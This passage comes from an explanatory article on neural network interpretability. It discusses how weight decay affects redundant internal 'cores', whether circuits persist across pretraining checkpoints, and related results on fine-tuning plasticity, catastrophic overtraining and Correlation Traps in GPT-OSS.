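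The role of weight decay is unclear because OpenCoder's developers did not publish the setting. In the one layer Wilam checked, the weight norms grew by more than 80%, so the weights were not simply shrinking. The evidence comes from one training run, and the model was still learning other things, which may have caused some of the change.

### Consequences for interpretability

Which checkpoint to analyse depends on the question. The algorithm is easiest to work out soon after generalisation, when the network uses fewer modes. Predicting how a finished model will respond to an edit requires testing the finished model. Researchers can do both by identifying the modes early and then looking for additional ones at the end. They should also state which checkpoint an explanation describes.

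If a network still works after the directions used by a proposed mechanism are removed, it may have backups or may have moved the computation. The result therefore doesn't refute the mechanism, but it does show that the network doesn't depend on those directions, which matters to anyone trying to delete a capability. Keeping only the old directions helps to tell the two cases apart. If the network still works, the old mechanism is intact and something else can also perform the computation. If it fails, researchers should look for the same operation elsewhere in the current checkpoint before rejecting the mechanism.

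In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted to pairs of activations from before and after those steps, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the activations still contained the information. Fitting the map required no labels, so updating a probe may take much less work than building a new one.

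Steering directions, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, need the same checks. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared directions that separate reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, so adding the old one would typically move activations less than half as far along the new one.

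Further training doesn't always make internal information harder to read. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a probe detected one kind of arithmetic error with a score between 0.80 and 0.84 (0.5 is guessing) across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. A stable score shows that the information is still there, but researchers can conclude that its direction has stayed the same only if they use the original probe throughout rather than retraining it.

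### The case for explaining the mature solution

There is a good case for explaining the redundant solution rather than the one present at generalisation. At generalisation, Schiffman's three networks used different sets of modes, so an explanation that names particular modes applies to only one training run. With all 26 modes active, the networks would share the same set, and the explanation would depend less on how each started. If weight decay leads to the minimum-norm solution, the mature network also shows which solution training favours.

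In experiments by Sager and colleagues, the number of neurons in use depended on the learning rule, even though the learned algorithm stayed the same. A small circuit may therefore reflect the choice of optimiser as much as the task, which is another reason not to treat a compact solution as the true one.

This argument works best for modular addition, where the number of modes sets a clear limit. The neuron groups in OpenCoder were still changing after two trillion tokens, so it isn't clear when that model would count as mature. A mature solution can also be hard to interpret, because the circular pattern that reveals the rotations disappears when all 26 modes are equally strong. Researchers may still need an earlier checkpoint to recognise what the mature network is doing.

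## What is known about large language models

Nobody appears to have tracked the size of a core while a large language model trained, with and without weight decay. The nearest evidence comes from finished models, from checkpoints saved during pretraining (the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of text), and from experiments on how well models adapt to new tasks. This evidence suggests that language models perform some computations redundantly and that weight decay changes their internals, but it doesn't show whether weight decay affects the redundancy.

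### Why small models may be a poor guide

Schiffman's explanation of core growth assumes that the loss is negligible after generalisation, so that weight decay dominates how the weights change. Language models never reach that point, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text, so the gradient keeps changing the weights until training ends. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters (weights). The lowest loss they reported after long training was 2.61, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 7%.

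The assumption may hold better for individual skills. In OpenCoder, Wilam found that the loss on tokens forced by Python's grammar levelled off within the first 4% of training. For that skill, the other 96% was training after generalisation, although gradients from everything else the model was learning kept moving the weights.

The data also differ, because pretraining often goes through its text only once. A model therefore gains little by memorising particular examples, and weight decay may have no memorised solution to remove. A language model must also share its activations among many tasks. Extra modes reduce the size of the weights less when they overlap, so a model with less spare room than Schiffman's networks benefits less from adding them.

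Finally, decay is weaker, because ω is usually 0.1 and the learning rate normally falls during pretraining. We can work out the total for LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model whose settings Meta published. It trained on 1 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, or 250,000 steps. Its learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that, averaging about 0.000165. With ω = 0.1, the number of decay timescales is

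250,000 × 0.000165 × 0.1 ≈ 4.1

| Stretch of training | Decay timescales |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, second half of pretraining | 1.0 |
| Modular addition, from the split to epoch 2,000 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, all of pretraining | 4.1 |
| Modular addition, from the split to the end | 57.3 |

The modular-addition cores had grown little after 3.3 timescales. If growth in language models also depends on the number of timescales elapsed, a run like LLaMA-7B's would end before most of it. The same run with ω = 1 would cover 41 timescales.

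### Cores in six finished models

Schiffman extracted cores from six pretrained models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). One task was subject–verb agreement, in which a model should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The score is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a prompt with a plural subject than after one with a singular subject. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preferences are completely reversed.

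A single axis in the last eighth or so of each model's layers controlled this behaviour:

| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 to 0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Remove the axis | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| Reverse the axis | 0.02 to 0.09 |

In one example, reversing the axis after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

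Removing the axis pushed the score well below chance, so the models' errors were systematic. This is probably because each prompt contained a second noun of the opposite number, such as "cabinets" after "key", and a model that can no longer use the subject's number may match the verb to the other noun. This would also explain why keeping only the axis worked better than leaving the model unchanged.

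A model could hold several redundant copies of "plural" and still have a one-dimensional core. Grammatical number in English has only two values, and ACE merges copies of an answer into one direction if they always vary together.

The task with Mary and John gives a clearer sign of redundancy. Schiffman measured cores at two places, the repeated name and the final token, and added their dimensions:

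| Model | Activations per layer | Dimensions to perform the task | Dimensions to disrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 49 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 23 | 62 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 24 | 67 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 26 | 143 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 51 | 108 |

In five of the models, disrupting the task took two to three times as many dimensions as performing it, and in Gemma-2 it took 5.5 times as many. The equivalent ratio in the modular-addition networks was 1.8 at epoch 2,000, but the comparison is loose because the thresholds differ. In the language models, the smaller core also had to reverse the answer when Schiffman flipped it at either place, so preserving the answer alone could take fewer dimensions.

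The larger core sizes may be underestimates. Schiffman chose the sizes so that removing the core lowered the score to 0.55 or less on one set of prompts. On sentences and names outside that set, the score after removal was between 0.53 and 0.69, with the highest values in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Fully disrupting the task on new prompts would therefore require removing more dimensions in most of the models. Removing the cores still lowered the score far more than removing random subspaces of the same size, which left it at 0.98 or above.

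Schiffman suggests that core growth may have caused the gap between performing and disrupting the task. The experiment can't test this, because it used only one checkpoint per model. The gap could have been just as large when each model first learned the task. Comparing the six models doesn't help, since they differ in size, architecture and training data. Even if the gap grew during training, we would need copies of the models trained without weight decay to know whether weight decay was responsible.

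### Circuits across pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can check whether a mechanism lasts by looking for it at many points in one training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for circuits, small sets of attention heads and MLPs that are enough to perform a task. The four simple tasks they studied included subject–verb agreement and the one with Mary and John.

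In one study, researchers scored every connection in the network at each checkpoint by how much the result would change if that connection were disturbed. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Attention heads that copy the correct name to the output appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through a run of 300 billion.

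The components then kept changing. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head helped the model continue sequences, such as days of the week, but lost that role near the end of training, just as a different head became better at it. The models' performance barely changed, because other heads took over.

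Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the models kept using the same method to find the right name. They split the method into three steps (detecting the repeated name, suppressing it, and copying the other name) and measured how much each step relied on the expected attention heads. That share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. It stayed stable after the circuit formed in all the models tested, from 160 million parameters up.

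This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when the parts that carry it out are replaced, at least for a simple task in one model family. Wilam's later study of OpenCoder found a similar turnover among neurons, but didn't establish what algorithm they carried out.

We can't tell from either result whether redundancy grows. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size fluctuated during training with no clear pattern, but they counted components, and one attention head can write to many dimensions. Their search also stopped once a circuit was good enough to perform the task, so it could leave out backups. For both reasons, they could have missed growth like that in modular addition, where only the number of dimensions needed to disrupt the task increased.

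Researchers could test this directly by running ACE on the Pythia checkpoints, using the task with Mary and John, from the point where the name-copying heads appear to the end of training. To isolate the effect of weight decay, they would also need to continue training copies of one checkpoint with different values of ω.

### Weight decay and later learning

The best evidence that weight decay matters inside language models comes from Han and colleagues, who studied how it affects plasticity, a model's ability to learn something new. They pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a specific task. The models came from two families and had up to 4 billion parameters. The twelve fine-tuning tasks covered reasoning, language understanding and safety.

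The best value of ω depended on whether they judged the models before or after fine-tuning:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best ω for pretraining loss | Best ω after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After fine-tuning, the best weight decay was always above the default of 0.1. In the longest runs, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the pretraining loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model then did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks. Stronger decay also helped when Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate or the fine-tuning settings.

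Stronger decay made linear probes for a text's sentiment or topic more accurate at almost every layer. This seems to be the opposite of the bracket experiment's result, but the probe there had to predict depth as a number, while these only sorted texts into two or four categories.

Weight decay also lowered the rank of the matrix, a product of two weight matrices, that determines which tokens each attention head attends to. The rank was about half of what it would otherwise be at ω = 1, but nearly full at the default of 0.1. The matrix that determines what information each head passes on kept almost full rank even at ω = 1.

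We can't tell from these changes what happened to the models' cores, because an attention head can use fewer directions to determine where it attends while the rest of the network holds more copies of the answer. The models were also trained with different values of ω from the start of pretraining, so we can't tell whether decay mattered while they were learning a skill or afterwards. Still, these models would be good for studying core growth, because with the same learning rate and number of steps, a model trained at ω = 1 goes through ten times as many decay timescales as one trained at 0.1.

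### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a question-answering benchmark. Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoint had performed better. They didn't find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

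They then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict that text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The benefit of more pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity up to a point, but beyond that point the models ended up worse.

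One explanation is the falling learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the current weights. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles this limit. They estimated sharpness in large models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, much as Springer and colleagues had done.

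Two of the models Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, were trained at a constant learning rate that was lowered near the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant stage and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. At that point, fine-tuning also began to erase more of SmolLM3's earlier abilities. If training on more tokens were enough to cause this loss, it should have grown during the constant stage too. Rofin and colleagues find this argument convincing but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

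The results from small models may still fit this explanation, even though Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. They used a cosine schedule, which stretches to fit the run, so with the same batch size, the run on 128 billion tokens would spend 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as the run on 4 billion. The length of that final stage seems to matter. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, a shorter decline in the learning rate gave a better balance between learning to write code and retaining earlier abilities. A higher peak learning rate also improved this balance, even when it made the pretraining loss worse.

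None of these comparisons isolates weight decay. Lowering the learning rate η also weakens decay, so the rise in sharpness could come from smaller gradient steps or from weaker decay. A higher peak learning rate also strengthens decay. To separate the effects of step size and decay, researchers could lower η as usual in one run, and in another lower η while raising the weight decay coefficient ω to keep ηω constant. If the second model stayed easier to fine-tune than the first, weaker decay would be part of the cause.

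Han and colleagues varied weight decay on its own, but their longest runs used about 140 billion tokens, whereas Springer and colleagues saw harm in a model of similar size only beyond 2.5 trillion. Han and colleagues also scored models on the new task, not on how much they forgot. Their models with stronger decay learned new tasks better, which counts against the worry that strong decay makes language models rigid by spreading each computation over too many dimensions. Sager and colleagues found that distributed networks were slower to adapt, but those networks differed in their learning rule, not in their weight decay.

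### Screening GPT-OSS for Correlation Traps

Prakash and Martin looked for signs of late overfitting in two much larger models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. They counted Correlation Traps, the outliers that remain in a weight matrix's spectrum after its entries are shuffled. They found many across the layers of both models and suggest that large language models may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways.

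The trap counts in GPT-OSS are weak evidence of anti-grokking, which is defined by a fall in accuracy on new inputs. Prakash and Martin didn't report such a fall for GPT-OSS. In the small networks, they could compare a failing model with an earlier checkpoint, from before it failed, that had no traps. They had no earlier checkpoints for GPT-OSS, so the traps could have been there while the models were still improving. A large model could also develop the unusually large weights that produce traps for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

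Prakash and Martin distinguish harmful traps from benign ones. Their test replaces a trap with a random vector, feeds random inputs to the original and altered models, and measures how much their output probabilities differ. In the small networks, larger differences went with larger changes in test accuracy. The test identifies traps that affect the output, but some of these may support correct answers, since replacing a trap often lowered accuracy. They report no results from this test on GPT-OSS and describe the trap counts as screening evidence that doesn't establish harmful behaviour.

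The screening provides even less evidence about weight decay, because it does not compare models trained with different values of ω. Counting traps in the language models that Han and colleagues trained would show whether weight decay reduces the number of traps, as it did in the small image classifier. The counts could then be compared with existing fine-tuning results for those models.
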